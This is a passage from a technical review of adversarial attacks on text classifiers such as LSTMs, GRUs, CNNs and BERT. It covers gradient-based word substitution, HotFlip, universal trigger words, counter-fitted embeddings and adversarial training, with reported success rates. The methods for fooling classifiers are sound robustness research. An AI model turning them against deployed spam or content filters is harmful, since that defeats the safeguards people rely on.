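The LSTM results of Chattopadhyay and colleagues show no sign that vulnerability grows with embedding dimension. On IMDB, accuracy on texts altered to fool the model was 26% with 100 dimensions and 28% with 1,100. On Twitter, it rose from 56.4% to 65.4%. But these figures do not test the $\sqrt{d}$ rule, because synonym replacement has no fixed budget in any norm. How the size of the replacements changed with dimension depended on the norm used to measure it. Between 200 and 1,100 dimensions, the typical L2 distance between original and altered IMDB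 reviews barely changed, from 15.9 to 15.1, while the L1 distance more than doubled, from 178 to 388, and the L-infinity distance fell from 3.4 to 2.1.

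## Turning a perturbed embedding into a different word

A perturbed embedding usually doesn't match any word, because words occupy isolated points in the embedding space. An attacker who can submit only text therefore needs a rule for choosing a real word, and the same gradient can lead to different words depending on the rule.

### A two-dimensional case

Suppose each embedding has two numbers, the original word is at (0, 0), and the gradient of the loss there is (2, 1). The attacker can replace the word with a near one at (1, 0) or a distant one at (3, −1). A step of length 0.3 along the gradient leads to (0.27, 0.13), which is 0.30 from the original word and 0.74 from the near word. Rounding to the nearest word therefore leaves the text unchanged. The step must be longer than 0.56 for rounding to give the near word, and longer than 3.35 for it to give the distant one.

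The attacker can also skip the step and score each word by its first-order effect on the loss, $g \cdot d$, where $d$ is the displacement from the original word. The near word scores 2 and the distant word scores 6 − 1 = 5, so this rule prefers the distant word. But that word is 3.16 away, where the approximation is least reliable. If the gradient changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance, the true change in the loss can differ from the prediction by up to $K \lVert d \rVert^2 / 2$. With $K = 1$, the near word raises the loss by between 1.5 and 2.5, while the distant word could raise it by anything from 0 to 10. (The sign-matching rule of Papernot and colleagues also ignores distance.)

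The two rules are more alike than they look. After a step of length $s$ along the gradient, the nearest word is the one with the largest value of

$$g \cdot d - \frac{\lVert g \rVert}{2s} \lVert d \rVert^2$$

The original word has $d = 0$, so it scores 0. Rounding ranks words by their first-order score minus a distance penalty that shrinks as the step gets longer. This penalty has the same form as the worst-case error above, so taking a short step amounts to assuming that the loss is strongly curved.

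### Rounding to the nearest word

Gong, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Texts with Gradient Methods*, applied several attacks designed for images to word embeddings, then replaced every perturbed vector with its nearest word. They used a version of GloVe, a public collection of word vectors based on which words occur together, with about 2.2 million entries of 300 numbers each. They attacked convolutional networks, which scan a text in short windows and carry no state forward, so the results are only indirect evidence about LSTMs and GRUs. They measured accuracy both before and after the replacement, and the table shows the results for the fast gradient sign method.

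| Data | Unaltered text | Before rounding | After rounding, step of 0.25 | After rounding, step of 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 87.9% | 12.1% | 67.7% | 13.3% |
| Reuters news, two topics | 98.5% | 1.5% | 96.8% | 65.0% |
| Reuters news, five topics | 87.0% | 11.3% | 84.6% | 58.8% |

Accuracy before rounding was the same at every step size from 0.25 to 0.40. On the two-class tasks, it equaled the error rate on unaltered text, as it would if the attack had reversed every prediction, including the wrong ones. At a step size of 0.25, only 2% to 3% of the accuracy loss on the news tasks remained after rounding, compared with about 27% on IMDB. At 0.40, 35% to 37% of the loss remained on the news tasks and 98% on IMDB.

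These steps are not small. Moving each of 300 coordinates by 0.25 moves a word by $0.25 \times \sqrt{300} \approx 4.3$. To see why rounding can still undo such a step, take a perturbation of length $\epsilon$ at an angle $\theta$ to the displacement $d$. The perturbed vector is closer to the replacement than to the original word only if

$$\epsilon \cos\theta > \lVert d \rVert / 2$$

In the two-dimensional case, the near word lies almost in the direction of the gradient, with a cosine of 0.89. In 300 dimensions, most displacements between words are probably nearly perpendicular to the gradient. If the cosine is 0.1, the perturbation has to be five times as long as the distance to the replacement.

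DeepFool, another of the attacks, gave similar results. It estimates the shortest perturbation that reaches the boundary between two labels and multiplies it by an overshoot factor. This factor is usually about 1.02 for images, but Gong and colleagues used 20 to 50 for text because rounding removed most smaller perturbations. On the five-topic news task, accuracy after rounding was 40.3% with a factor of 20 and 14.0% with a factor of 50, compared with 11.6% before rounding.

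The resulting texts often differed from the originals in only a few words, but the new words could be strange. In one review, "cliché" became "TahitiNut". In another, a rating of 4/10 became 7/10, which changes the reviewer's verdict. Gong and colleagues measured the texts' quality by distances between word vectors, without asking people to read them, so some of the changed labels may have been correct for the new texts.

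### Rounding on recurrent networks

In *Universal Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, Behjati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues looked for a short sequence of words that would cause errors in LSTMs when inserted into any news article. Starting from random words, they went through the training articles, moved each inserted word's embedding along the gradient of the loss, and replaced the result with the word whose vector had the most similar direction.

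Behjati and colleagues rounded to a word after every step, so rounding would have undone any step that was too short. In the two-dimensional case, two steps of 0.3 with rounding after each leave the original word in place, while a single step of 0.6 reaches the near word. Behjati and colleagues found that multiplying the gradient by 1 gave steps long enough to move between words.

The table gives accuracy on news articles with four topics when the words came at the beginning.

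| Words inserted | LSTM, last state | LSTM, mean pooling | Bidirectional LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.4% | 92.8% | 93.2% |
| 1 | 49.7% | 87.9% | 89.1% |
| 3 | 25.4% | 25.2% | 28.5% |
| 5 | 25.8% | 25.0% | 25.0% |

The single word "abandonware" cut the first network's accuracy almost in half. Five random words lowered accuracy by only about 5%, so the search mattered a great deal. A network that assigns every article to the same topic gets 25% accuracy, and here that topic was nearly always science and technology.

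In the LSTM that used only its last state, inserting one word at the beginning of an article lowered accuracy far more than inserting one at the end, which left accuracy at 88.7%. The first word's effect therefore lasted through the article, even though every later word updated the state. Behjati and colleagues did not examine the gates, and the first word may have had extra influence because the network reads it from its initial state. Even so, this result is more direct evidence than gradient measurements that a gated network can carry an early disturbance to its output.

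Inserting a word is easier than replacing one, since the attacker doesn't have to find a substitute for an existing word. If a sports report opened with "abandonware", a reader would still recognise it as a sports report but would notice that something was wrong.

Sooksatra, Khanal and Rivas (2024), in *On Adversarial Examples for Text Classification by Perturbing Latent Representations*, avoided rounding by encoding a whole text as a vector with one network, perturbing that vector with the fast gradient sign method, and using an LSTM to generate a new text from the result. They attacked a two-layer LSTM with 90% accuracy on the same kind of news articles. With a perturbation of 0.05 per coordinate, the success rate ranged from about 15% for world news to 33% for science and technology.

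This method always produces words, but the new text may not be about the same thing as the original. Even without a perturbation, the writing network turned a report on Olympic cycling medals into one about Indian cricket. Sooksatra and colleagues required only that the classifier give the rewritten text its original label before the attack. They didn't use human judges or compare the results with random perturbations of the same size, so it's unclear how many of the successes were real errors by the classifier.

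### Scoring every replacement with one gradient

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2018), in *HotFlip*, introduced an attack that applies the first-order score directly to possible replacements. They represented each symbol as a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in the symbol's position and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying this vector by the embedding table selects the symbol's embedding. The derivative of the loss with respect to position $b$ is therefore $e_b \cdot g$, where $e_b$ is the embedding of symbol $b$ and $g$ is the gradient at the current embedding. The estimated effect of replacing symbol $a$ with $b$ is

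$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial L}{\partial x^{(a)}} = (e_b - e_a) \cdot g$$

This is the score that ranked the distant word higher in the two-dimensional case. Its advantage is speed. Testing every one-word change to a 71-word review, with 10,000 possible replacements for each word, would mean running the network 710,000 times, whereas HotFlip needs one forward pass, one backward pass and some multiplication.

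To make several changes to a text, Ebrahimi and colleagues used a beam search. It keeps the most promising partly altered texts, computes new gradients for each, and adds one change at a time.

Their main target used a convolutional layer to turn each word's characters into a vector, then fed those vectors to a two-layer LSTM. The attack could change up to 10% of an article's characters, provided that no altered word was itself in the vocabulary. It made the network misclassify more than 90% of the test articles by topic with at least 90% confidence. When the confidence threshold was lowered to 50%, the attack needed to change an average of 4.18% of the characters. The changes had little effect on human readers, whose median accuracy fell from 87.49% to 85.71%.

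HotFlip did much worse on whole words. Ebrahimi and colleagues tested it on a convolutional sentiment classifier and allowed a replacement only if the two words had the same part of speech and their vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.8. They also excluded common function words and different forms of the same word. With one or two replacements, they made the classifier mislabel 41 sentences, 2% of those it had classified correctly. In one negative review, replacing "good" with "terrific" caused the error.

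The gap between the two success rates can't be attributed solely to the difference between characters and words, because the tasks, networks and numbers of changes also differed. But the word-level result shows that the attack loses most of its effectiveness when a replacement must stay close to the original in meaning and grammar.

### Searching over sets of words

A first-order score estimates the effect of each replacement without testing it. Lei, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, used the gradient only to decide where to make changes:

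1. Build a list of up to 15 allowed replacements for each word, based on similar meaning and on how natural a language model finds the altered text.
2. Compute the length of the gradient at each word and select the five words with the longest gradients.
3. Run the network on every combination of allowed replacements for those five words.
4. Keep the best combination and repeat until the attack succeeds or reaches its limit on changed words.

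With three allowed replacements for each of the five words, step 3 tests $4^5 = 1{,}024$ versions, including those that leave some words unchanged. This is slower than HotFlip, but it measures the actual effect of changing several words together. It can still miss a word if a saturated gate makes that word's gradient small.

Lei and colleagues compared ways of choosing replacement words in attacks on convolutional classifiers. Each method had the same allowed words and could change up to 20% of each text. On Yelp reviews, choosing by the first-order score succeeded 9.1% of the time, testing single replacements on the network 45.0%, and their own method 55.9%. The methods ranked the same on news and spam. They suggest that synonyms often lie too far apart for the first-order approximation to work. They attribute the first-order method to Gong and colleagues, although Gong's attack rounds perturbed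 vectors instead.

#### What the guarantee covers

No known fast method can find the best set of replacements for every classifier. Lei and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-hard, so a fast solution would also give fast solutions to many famous problems that seem to have none. A greedy search adds the most useful change at each stage. Its result is at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible if the changes have diminishing returns (submodularity), meaning that making other changes first never makes a change more useful.

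For recurrent networks, Lei and colleagues proved the property only for a vanilla RNN with a single hidden unit, positive recurrent and output weights, and a concave activation function, meaning one whose slope never increases. The usual $\tanh$ is not concave for negative inputs, so the theorem also excludes many one-unit networks.

Gates can break the property. Suppose replacing word A adds 1 to an LSTM's cell state, but a later forget gate multiplies that by 0.1. Replacing word B raises the gate to 0.9 but adds nothing itself. Replacing word C, which comes after the gate, adds 0.2. On their own, the three changes add 0.1, 0 and 0.2 to the final cell state, but A and B together add 0.9. A greedy attacker with two replacements picks C first and then A, for a total of 0.3, a third of what A and B would add. The guarantee therefore does not extend to LSTMs, although greedy attacks on them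 can still work well.

#### Results on an LSTM

Lei and colleagues attacked a one-layer LSTM with 512 hidden units on three tasks. The middle column of results in the table shows their implementation of an earlier greedy attack, which tested single replacements without gradients. The last column shows their own attack, which paraphrased whole sentences and then replaced words.

| Task | Accuracy on unaltered text | Up to 50% of words replaced | Up to 20% of words replaced, plus paraphrased sentences |
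|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news | 93.3% | 22.8% | 16.5% |
| Spam | 99.7% | 37.6% | 31.1% |
| Yelp reviews | 96.4% | 29.2% | 30.0% |

Much of the attack's success came from paraphrasing sentences. When it could replace only 10% of the words in a Yelp review and could not paraphrase sentences, it succeeded on about 5% of reviews. Allowing it to paraphrase up to 60% of the sentences first raised the success rate to almost 60%. Replacing half the words also changes a text substantially, so neither column shows that a few synonyms are enough to fool the network.

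Five people labelled a small sample of original and altered texts. Their majority vote was equally accurate on both versions for spam and Yelp, but its accuracy on news fell from 70% for the original texts to 50% for the altered ones. Some of the apparent errors on news may therefore reflect a change in meaning, though the sample was too small to confirm this.

### Antonyms near synonyms

The attacks depend on which words have nearby embeddings. Antonyms such as "good" and "bad" often do, because people use them in similar contexts. In *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016) reported that the five nearest GloVe neighbours of "expensive" included "cheaper" and "inexpensive", and that the nearest neighbour of "east" was "west".

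Rounding a perturbed embedding to the nearest word will often reverse the meaning of the sentence, in which case the classifier is right to change its label. A study that counts every changed label as a success will therefore overstate how well the attack works.

Antonyms that lie close together may also make the classifier more vulnerable. If "good" and "bad" are 0.5 apart and swapping them has to change the margin by 2, the average slope of the margin between them must be 4, whatever the network's architecture. If they were 1 apart, a slope of 2 would be enough. A steeper slope lets a small perturbation change the output more. This follows from the geometry, but these studies did not measure how much it contributes to attack success. A classifier that trains its own embeddings can reduce the slope by moving the two words apart.

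Mrkšić and colleagues developed counter-fitting to correct the vectors after training. With the distance between two words defined as $1 - \cos$ of the angle between their vectors, the method minimises the sum

$$\sum_{\text{antonyms}} \max(0,\, 1 - d'_{uw}) \;+ \sum_{\text{synonyms}} d'_{uw} \;+ \sum_{\text{neighbours}} \max(0,\, d'_{ij} - d_{ij})$$

where $d$ is the old distance and $d'$ is the new one. The first term pushes antonyms apart until their vectors are perpendicular. The second pulls synonyms together, and the third keeps words that were close from drifting apart. Two antonyms with a cosine of 0.7, for instance, have a distance of 0.3 and contribute a penalty of 0.7.

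Counter-fitting used 12,802 antonym pairs and 31,828 synonym pairs from existing dictionaries and databases, for a vocabulary of 76,427 words. It raised the correlation between GloVe distances and human similarity ratings from 0.41 to 0.58 and removed "cheaper" and "inexpensive" from the nearest neighbours of "expensive". It also raised the correlation for Paragram, another set of word vectors, from 0.69 to 0.74, but Paragram still placed "dinner" too close to "breakfast" afterwards.

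Mrkšić and colleagues tested counter-fitted vectors on word similarity and dialogue systems, but not against adversarial attacks. Replacing a classifier's embeddings with these vectors might make its output change less steeply between antonyms. But an attacker could also use them to find better synonyms. Lei and colleagues already had a similar advantage because they built their replacement lists from Paragram vectors, which represent similarity better than GloVe vectors do.

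Counter-fitting helps less in languages with fewer dictionaries. *A Hybrid Protocol for Large-Scale Semantic Dataset Generation in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes the similarity of antonym vectors as a continuing problem and notes that counter-fitting needs lists of word pairs prepared in advance. *Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) points out that Turkish has so many inflected and derived forms that existing lists cover too few of them.

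### Uneven density and shared directions

Some words have more close neighbours than others. By the half-distance rule, a short perturbation can change a word whose embedding is in a crowded region but would round back to the original word in a sparse one. The same $\epsilon$ may therefore let an attacker change some words easily and others hardly at all.

In a related argument, Ebrahimi and colleagues argue that character-level models are more likely to go wrong under small changes because their possible inputs fill the vector space more densely than the words in a fixed dictionary do. These models compute a vector for any string, including misspellings. After the attack changed "past" to "pas!t", for example, the nearest words to its vector were "pasturing", "pasture" and "pastor". This example is consistent with the argument, but the researchers did not measure density or compare it with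 attack success.

Word vectors may also crowd into a few directions. In an extreme case, every embedding has a first coordinate of 5, and the words differ only in the second. If the gradient is (2, 1), a continuous perturbation can change both coordinates and raise the loss by up to 2.24 per unit of length. A replacement word can change only the second coordinate, so it raises the loss by at most 1 per unit. Crowding would then make a network look more vulnerable to continuous perturbations than it is to word replacements.

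Crowding could also help an attacker by weakening a cosine similarity limit. In the same example, the words at (5, 1) and (5, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.92, so they would pass the 0.8 threshold that Ebrahimi and colleagues used, even if they had opposite meanings. Both effects are plausible, but testing them would require attacking the same classifier with more and less crowded embeddings.

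### Training on perturbations toward real words

Miyato and colleagues let their training perturbations point in any direction. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text*, restricted them to directions that lead to other words. For each word in a review, they took the ten nearest words and computed a vector of length 1, $u_k$, pointing to each. The perturbation was a weighted sum of these vectors,

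$$r = \sum_k \alpha_k u_k,$$

and the method chose the weights $\alpha_k$ to raise the loss as much as possible, according to the first-order approximation. Their sentiment classifier was an LSTM that used its last state.

The weight for each neighbour is proportional to $g \cdot u_k$, the first-order score divided by the distance to that word. In the two-dimensional case, this value is 2 for the near word and 1.58 for the distant one, which reverses the ranking given by the undivided score. But the resulting perturbation points between the two words rather than towards either. A weight can also be negative, which moves the perturbation away from that word.

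In *Interpretable Adversarial Training for Text*, Barham and Feizi (2019) addressed this by letting each embedding move only toward the neighbour whose direction best matched the ordinary perturbation. They also left 75% of the words in each review unchanged. They compared the methods on IMDB with one-directional LSTMs. The last column shows perplexity, which measures how poorly a separate language model predicts the perturbed reviews. The unperturbed reviews had a perplexity of 117.93.

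| Training | Accuracy on unaltered reviews | Perplexity of perturbed reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.83% | – |
| Ordinary, after language-model training | 92.69% | – |
| Perturbations in any direction | 93.58% | 122.53 |
| Method of Sato and colleagues | 93.58% | 123.86 |
| Method of Barham and Feizi | 93.54% | 119.02 |

The three kinds of perturbation improved accuracy by almost the same amount, so directing them toward real words made the perturbed reviews easier to interpret but didn't improve accuracy further. Barham and Feizi's perturbations also produced the least surprising text. These results come from the best of at least five evaluations per model, and differences of a few hundredths of a percentage point mean little.

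A perturbation can point toward another word without reaching it. With the settings that worked best for all three methods, each perturbed vector still lay closer to its original word than to any other, so rounding to the nearest word would have left the reviews unchanged. Barham and Feizi did not report accuracy under attack, so it's unknown whether either restriction made the LSTM harder to fool with real word replacements. Dong and colleagues' synonym mixtures did make their LSTMs much harder to fool, perhaps because the mixtures extend all the way to the replacement words.

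Ebrahimi and colleagues compared training on embedding noise with training on real character changes, using their character-level network. After ordinary training, attacks succeeded 98.2% of the time. Training on unrestricted perturbations of the character embeddings reduced this to 87.4%, and training on actual character changes reduced it to 69.3%. Resistance to continuous perturbations therefore carried over only slightly to real changes, at least for this network. Training on character changes had the advantage of using the same kind of change as the attack.

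### How much of the vulnerability survives

The results of Gong and colleagues come closest to a direct answer. The share of lost accuracy that remained after rounding ranged from 2% to 98%, depending on the task and the length of the step. These studies give no equivalent figure for LSTMs or GRUs because none of them measured the same recurrent network before and after rounding.

Attacks on recurrent networks show that they remain seriously vulnerable even when the attacker is restricted to real words. Behjati and colleagues halved an LSTM's accuracy by inserting one word, and the greedy attack that Lei and colleagues implemented caused most predictions to fail when it could replace half the words. The vulnerability is much smaller when the attacker has to preserve the text. The attack that changed at most 10% of the words in each Yelp review succeeded on about 5% of the reviews. A continuous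 attack therefore probably overstates the danger to a classifier that accepts only text, especially if the attacker can change only a few words and has to preserve the meaning.

But a failed attempt to round a continuous perturbation is weak evidence that a classifier is safe. Replacements with low gradient scores may still work, and the comparison on convolutional networks suggests that this is common. With the same lists of allowed words, searching found successful replacements for about six times as many Yelp reviews as using the first-order score did.

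## Attack results for LSTMs, other recurrent networks and other architectures

No published study of text appears to have trained a vanilla RNN, a GRU and an LSTM on the same texts with the same embeddings, then run the same gradient-guided attack on each with the same budget. That would be the cleanest way to find out whether gates make a text classifier easier to fool. Papernot and colleagues attacked an LSTM and a vanilla RNN, but on different tasks, and so did Deka and colleagues. The closest available comparisons either search for replacement words without gradients or use data other than text.

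### Vanilla RNNs, GRUs and LSTMs on the same data

*One Forward is Enough for Neural Network Training via Likelihood Ratio Method* (2023) has the most closely matched comparison on text. The paper is about training networks without backpropagation, but it also trained a vanilla RNN, a GRU and an LSTM with backpropagation as baselines. All three sorted news articles into four topics, using the same 100-dimensional GloVe vectors and 64 hidden units. PWWS and a genetic attack could then replace up to 25% of the words in each of 200 articles.

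| Network | Accuracy on unaltered articles | Under PWWS | Under the genetic attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla RNN | 64.4% | 50.0% | 37.0% |
| GRU | 88.2% | 58.5% | 56.5% |
| LSTM | 89.4% | 59.0% | 59.5% |

The vanilla RNN had the lowest accuracy under both attacks, but it also had the lowest accuracy before them, which the researchers attribute to vanishing gradients. Whether it lost more accuracy than the gated networks depends on the measure. Under PWWS it lost 14 points and they lost about 30. As a share of original accuracy, it lost less than they did under PWWS (22% against 34%) but more under the genetic attack (43% against 33% to 36%). The GRU and the LSTM are practically tied, since each accuracy under attack was measured on 200 articles and has a standard error of about 3.5 points.

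The training method affected robustness far more than the choice between a GRU and an LSTM. The researchers also trained the networks with evolution strategies, a method that tries random changes to the weights and moves toward those that lower the loss. An LSTM trained this way was about as accurate as the ordinary LSTM on unaltered articles, at 85.7%, but it was much easier to fool, with accuracy of only 31.5% under PWWS and 21.0% under the genetic attack. The GRU did about as badly, and the vanilla RNN did slightly better, at 36.5% and 23.5%.

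This task also requires little gating. Shuffling the words lowered each network's score by less than 2 points, so none of them relied much on word order, and the experiment provides little evidence about how gates handle phrases like "not bad".

*Improving Sequence Modeling Ability of Recurrent Neural Networks via Sememes* (2019) compares the LSTM and GRU on a harder task, judging whether one sentence follows from another. A genetic attack succeeded on 65.5% of examples against the LSTM and 66.3% against the GRU. Success rates against the bidirectional versions were within one percentage point of these.

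Some studies compare gradient-guided attacks across architectures on sequences other than text. *On the Susceptibility and Robustness of Time Series Models through Adversarial Attack* (Galib and Bashyal, 2023) tested seven time-series models with three attacks, including the fast gradient sign method. All seven were vulnerable, especially the GRU and the vanilla RNN. Only the first of these two has gates, so the result is hard to explain if gates have one consistent effect on vulnerability. *Generic Black-Box End-to-End Attack Against State of the Art API Call Based* (Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues, 2017) attacked malware classifiers and reported success rates of 100.0% for the vanilla RNN, 99.99% for the LSTM and 100.0% for the GRU, which are too close to rank the architectures.

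### One-word replacements in an LSTM and BERT

Researchers have compared LSTMs with transformers more often than with vanilla RNNs. A transformer doesn't need to pass a state from word to word, because it uses self-attention, which computes each word's new vector as a weighted average over all the words in the text, with weights that depend on the words.

In *On the Robustness of Self-Attentive Models*, Hsieh, Cheng and colleagues (2019) attacked a bidirectional LSTM (90.7% accurate on Yelp reviews), BERT (93.7%), and a three-layer version of BERT without pre-training (87.3%). They selected 100 test reviews that all three models classified correctly and let each attack replace one word.

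The greedy attack chooses a position by replacing each word in turn with a vector of zeros and measuring how much the predicted probability changes. It then tries random vocabulary words in that position until one changes the label or none are left. A second version prioritizes replacements that keep the model's vector for the whole sentence close to the original. Other attacks choose the position by attention weight or try synonyms from a list, and none of them uses gradients.

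| Attack on Yelp reviews | LSTM | BERT | BERT without pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random word in a random position | 1.1% | 0.8% | 1% |
| Synonyms from a list | 27% | 6% | 15% |
| Word with the lowest attention | 16% | 11% | 32% |
| Word with the highest attention | 62% | 17% | 35% |
| Greedy | 79% | 52% | 53% |
| Greedy, similar sentence vector | 78% | 50% | 53% |

Under the greedy attack, pre-training made almost no difference to BERT, and both versions were harder to fool than the LSTM. The version without pre-training was also less accurate than the LSTM on ordinary reviews, so accuracy doesn't explain why it was more robust. In the table, replacing the word that received the least attention fooled BERT without pre-training twice as often as it fooled the LSTM, which is an exception to Hsieh and colleagues' description of the self-attention models as consistently more robust.

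Attacks on other tasks also tended to affect LSTMs more than transformers. On MultiNLI, which also tests whether one sentence follows from another, the greedy attack succeeded 95% of the time on the LSTM and 75% on BERT. With synonyms from a list, the rates were 63% and 56%, a difference well within sampling error for 100 examples. In translation, an attack that changed up to three words to force a chosen word into the output worked on 27.5% of sentences for an LSTM and 10.5% for a transformer. One typo per sentence lowered the LSTM's BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, from 25.10 to 13.44, and the transformer's from 34.90 to 26.02.

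The LSTM in the Yelp test had an attention layer, which combines the states after all the words into a weighted average and so gives every word a short path to the output, much as mean pooling does. In one published example, "I truly enjoyed my visit here", replacing "my" with "cello" lowered the attention weight of "enjoyed" from 0.528 to 0.309, raised that of "visit" from 0.090 to 0.267 and turned the prediction negative. The success rate of 62% for the word with the highest attention also suggests that the attention layer caused much of the weakness. An LSTM that passes only its last state to the classifier might have been more or less vulnerable.

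#### How many of the altered reviews were real errors

Hsieh and colleagues asked people to label the reviews produced by the second greedy attack. The raters gave the original label to 52.1% of the reviews altered to fool the LSTM and 68.8% of those altered to fool BERT. Random guessing between the two labels would match the original 50% of the time.

If these percentages apply to all the successful attacks, about 41% of the reviews were misclassified by the LSTM but kept their meaning for readers (0.78 × 0.521), compared with about 34% for BERT (0.50 × 0.688). The gap shrinks from 28 points to about 6, which is too small to be reliable with 100 reviews. The calculation is rough because raters also make mistakes on unaltered reviews, but it weakens the case that BERT is much more robust than the LSTM.

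The attack's design probably contributed to the difference in quality. It measured similarity with the sentence vectors of whichever model it was attacking, and Hsieh and colleagues found that BERT's vectors reflected meaning better. The similarity limit was therefore looser when the attack targeted the LSTM.

### Why a changed word might spread less through self-attention

Hsieh and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. In a self-attention layer with a single head (one set of attention weights), the new vector for word $i$ is

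$$z_i = \sum_j \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}}\, W^V x_j, \qquad s_{ij} = x_i^\top W^Q (W^K)^\top x_j$$

where $W^Q$, $W^K$ and $W^V$ are trained matrices. Suppose an attacker adds $\delta$ to the embedding of word $p$. For every other word $i$, only one score changes, and it changes by

$$s'_{ip} - s_{ip} = x_i^\top W^Q (W^K)^\top \delta$$

This is the product of $x_i$ with a fixed vector. In a space with many dimensions, most vectors are nearly perpendicular to any fixed one, so most words should barely change their attention to word $p$. The theorem makes this precise for embeddings spread uniformly over a sphere of radius 1 in $d$ dimensions:

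$$\mathrm{E}\,|s'_{ip} - s_{ip}| \le \frac{\lVert W^Q \rVert\, \lVert W^K \rVert\, \lVert \delta \rVert}{\sqrt{d}}$$

The expected change in a score is at most 0.125 when the matrix norms are 2, the perturbation has length 0.5 and there are 256 dimensions. Hsieh and colleagues contrast this with a vanilla RNN, where changing one word alters the state at that word and every later one.

The theorem leaves out much of what happens in a real transformer. Trained embeddings are not uniform on a sphere, and if they share a common direction, a perturbation could shift the scores of all the words at once. The bound covers only the scores, but the changed word also enters the weighted average. If word $i$ gives word $p$ a weight of 0.1, then $z_i$ changes by $0.1\, W^V \delta$ even if no score changes. The bound also describes only a single layer. Hsieh and colleagues observed that in BERT the changes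 were confined to a few words after the first layer but gradually spread to the whole text in later layers.

The recurrent half of the comparison is even weaker. The argument shows that every later state changes but not by how much, and a disturbance that shrinks at each word soon becomes negligible. It also uses the vanilla RNN's equation, which has no gates, although the attacked network was an LSTM.

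Measurements give the explanation some support. When the greedy attack changed one word, the LSTM's vectors changed by an average of 83% of their original length, compared with 56% for BERT. However, the attack chose different replacement words for the two models, which could account for part of the difference.

### Trigger words and artefacts in the training data

*Exploring the Vulnerability of Natural Language Processing Models via Universal Adversarial Texts* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2021) compared architectures under a gradient-based attack. The attack looks for three trigger words that push any text toward a chosen class when inserted at the beginning. It averages the gradient at the trigger's embeddings over a batch of texts and uses HotFlip's first-order score to choose better words.

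The targets were an LSTM that used only its last state, a convolutional network (CNN) and a network with one self-attention layer. Each learned its own embeddings or used fixed ones from GloVe, FastText (another public collection of word vectors) or the last layer of BERT. The table shows the percentage of texts from other classes that the network assigned to the chosen class ("negative" for the reviews and "business" for the news).

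| Data | Network | Own embeddings | GloVe | FastText | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 film reviews | LSTM | 53 | 43 | 85 | 43 |
| | CNN | 100 | 100 | 100 | 25 |
| | Self-attention | 43 | 100 | 100 | 16 |
| Yelp reviews | LSTM | 55 | 81 | 58 | 16 |
| | CNN | 100 | 91 | 100 | 24 |
| | Self-attention | 15 | 97 | 98 | 10 |
| AG News | LSTM | 30 | 30 | 20 | 0 |
| | CNN | 100 | 88 | 100 | 4 |
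| | Self-attention | 2 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Inserting three words could make the CNN misclassify every text, even though it has no gates and carries no state from word to word. This is the clearest evidence that the vulnerability is not specific to gated recurrence. With their own embeddings, all the LSTMs were less vulnerable than the CNNs.

Li and colleagues conclude that LSTMs and CNNs are more vulnerable than self-attention networks, but this holds only when the networks use their own embeddings, and even then the LSTM was only 10 points worse on SST-2. With GloVe or FastText vectors, the self-attention network was more vulnerable than the LSTM in all four comparisons across the two sets of reviews. The self-attention network's advantage therefore can't come from its architecture alone.

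BERT's vectors made most networks harder to fool. But BERT uses many layers of self-attention to compute them from the whole text, including the trigger. An LSTM that takes these vectors as input is the last stage of a transformer, so we can learn little from it about LSTMs on their own.

#### Words that predict a label too well

Li and colleagues trace the difference between architectures to artefacts in the training data, meaning words that happen to occur mostly with one label. They measure this with pointwise mutual information:

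$$\mathrm{PMI}(w, y) = \log \frac{p(w, y)}{p(w)\,p(y)}$$

The value is 0 if word $w$ is no more common in class $y$ than elsewhere. Business articles make up a quarter of AG News, but 220 of the 238 occurrences of "Spitzer", one of the CNN's triggers, were in business articles, so its value is $\ln(0.924/0.25) \approx 1.3$. One of the LSTM's triggers, "quickinfo", occurred 1,813 times, always in business articles. Only 8 of the 41 occurrences of "restrain", a trigger for the self-attention network on Yelp, were in negative reviews.

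To test the explanation, Li and colleagues used each of the five SST-2 words with the highest PMI as a trigger. These triggers fooled the LSTM 10% to 20% of the time and the CNN 10% to 50% of the time, but never the self-attention network. The explanation fits the known behavior of trained recurrent classifiers. A network that adds up evidence along one direction of its state will give heavy weight to any word that reliably accompanied a label, even if the word's meaning is irrelevant.

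These single words were weaker than the three-word triggers, so artefacts probably account for only part of the LSTM's weakness. Artefacts also can't explain why self-attention networks with GloVe vectors failed on 97% to 100% of reviews. The evidence is incomplete, and retraining the networks on data without the artefacts would be a more direct test.

Some triggers also expressed sentiment. Li and colleagues excluded sentiment words, but "Horrible" and "inedible" still appeared among the LSTM's triggers on Yelp. A negative prediction is partly justified when such a word is added to a review.

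#### Triggers that transfer through shared embeddings

Triggers built for one network often worked on another with the same embeddings. On Yelp, triggers found with a FastText LSTM were 80% as successful on the FastText CNN as the CNN's own triggers, and 42% as successful on the FastText self-attention network as that network's own. On networks with GloVe vectors, they were between 0% and 20% as successful. On SST-2, triggers from the FastText LSTM were at least 70% as successful on every network, whether it used FastText or GloVe vectors, so shared embeddings mattered less there.

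The first Yelp result shows that an attacker can use an LSTM's gradients to find a weakness and then exploit it in a network without gates. Much of that weakness must therefore lie in the embeddings and training data that the two networks share.

### Removing and adding ordinary words

Classifiers also encounter changes that were not designed to fool them. In *On Sensitivity of Deep Learning Based Text Classification Algorithms to Practical Input*, Miyajiwala, Ladkat and colleagues (2022) removed punctuation and stop words (very common words such as "the" and "of") from either the training texts or the test texts, but not both. When only the test texts are stripped, they lack words that were present in training. When only the training texts are stripped, the test texts contain extra words, and the CNN and LSTM map each word absent from the stripped vocabulary to the unknown-word entry.

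The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each network lost, compared with its accuracy on the kind of text it was trained on. A negative number means accuracy rose. The CNN and LSTM started with FastText vectors and adjusted them during training.

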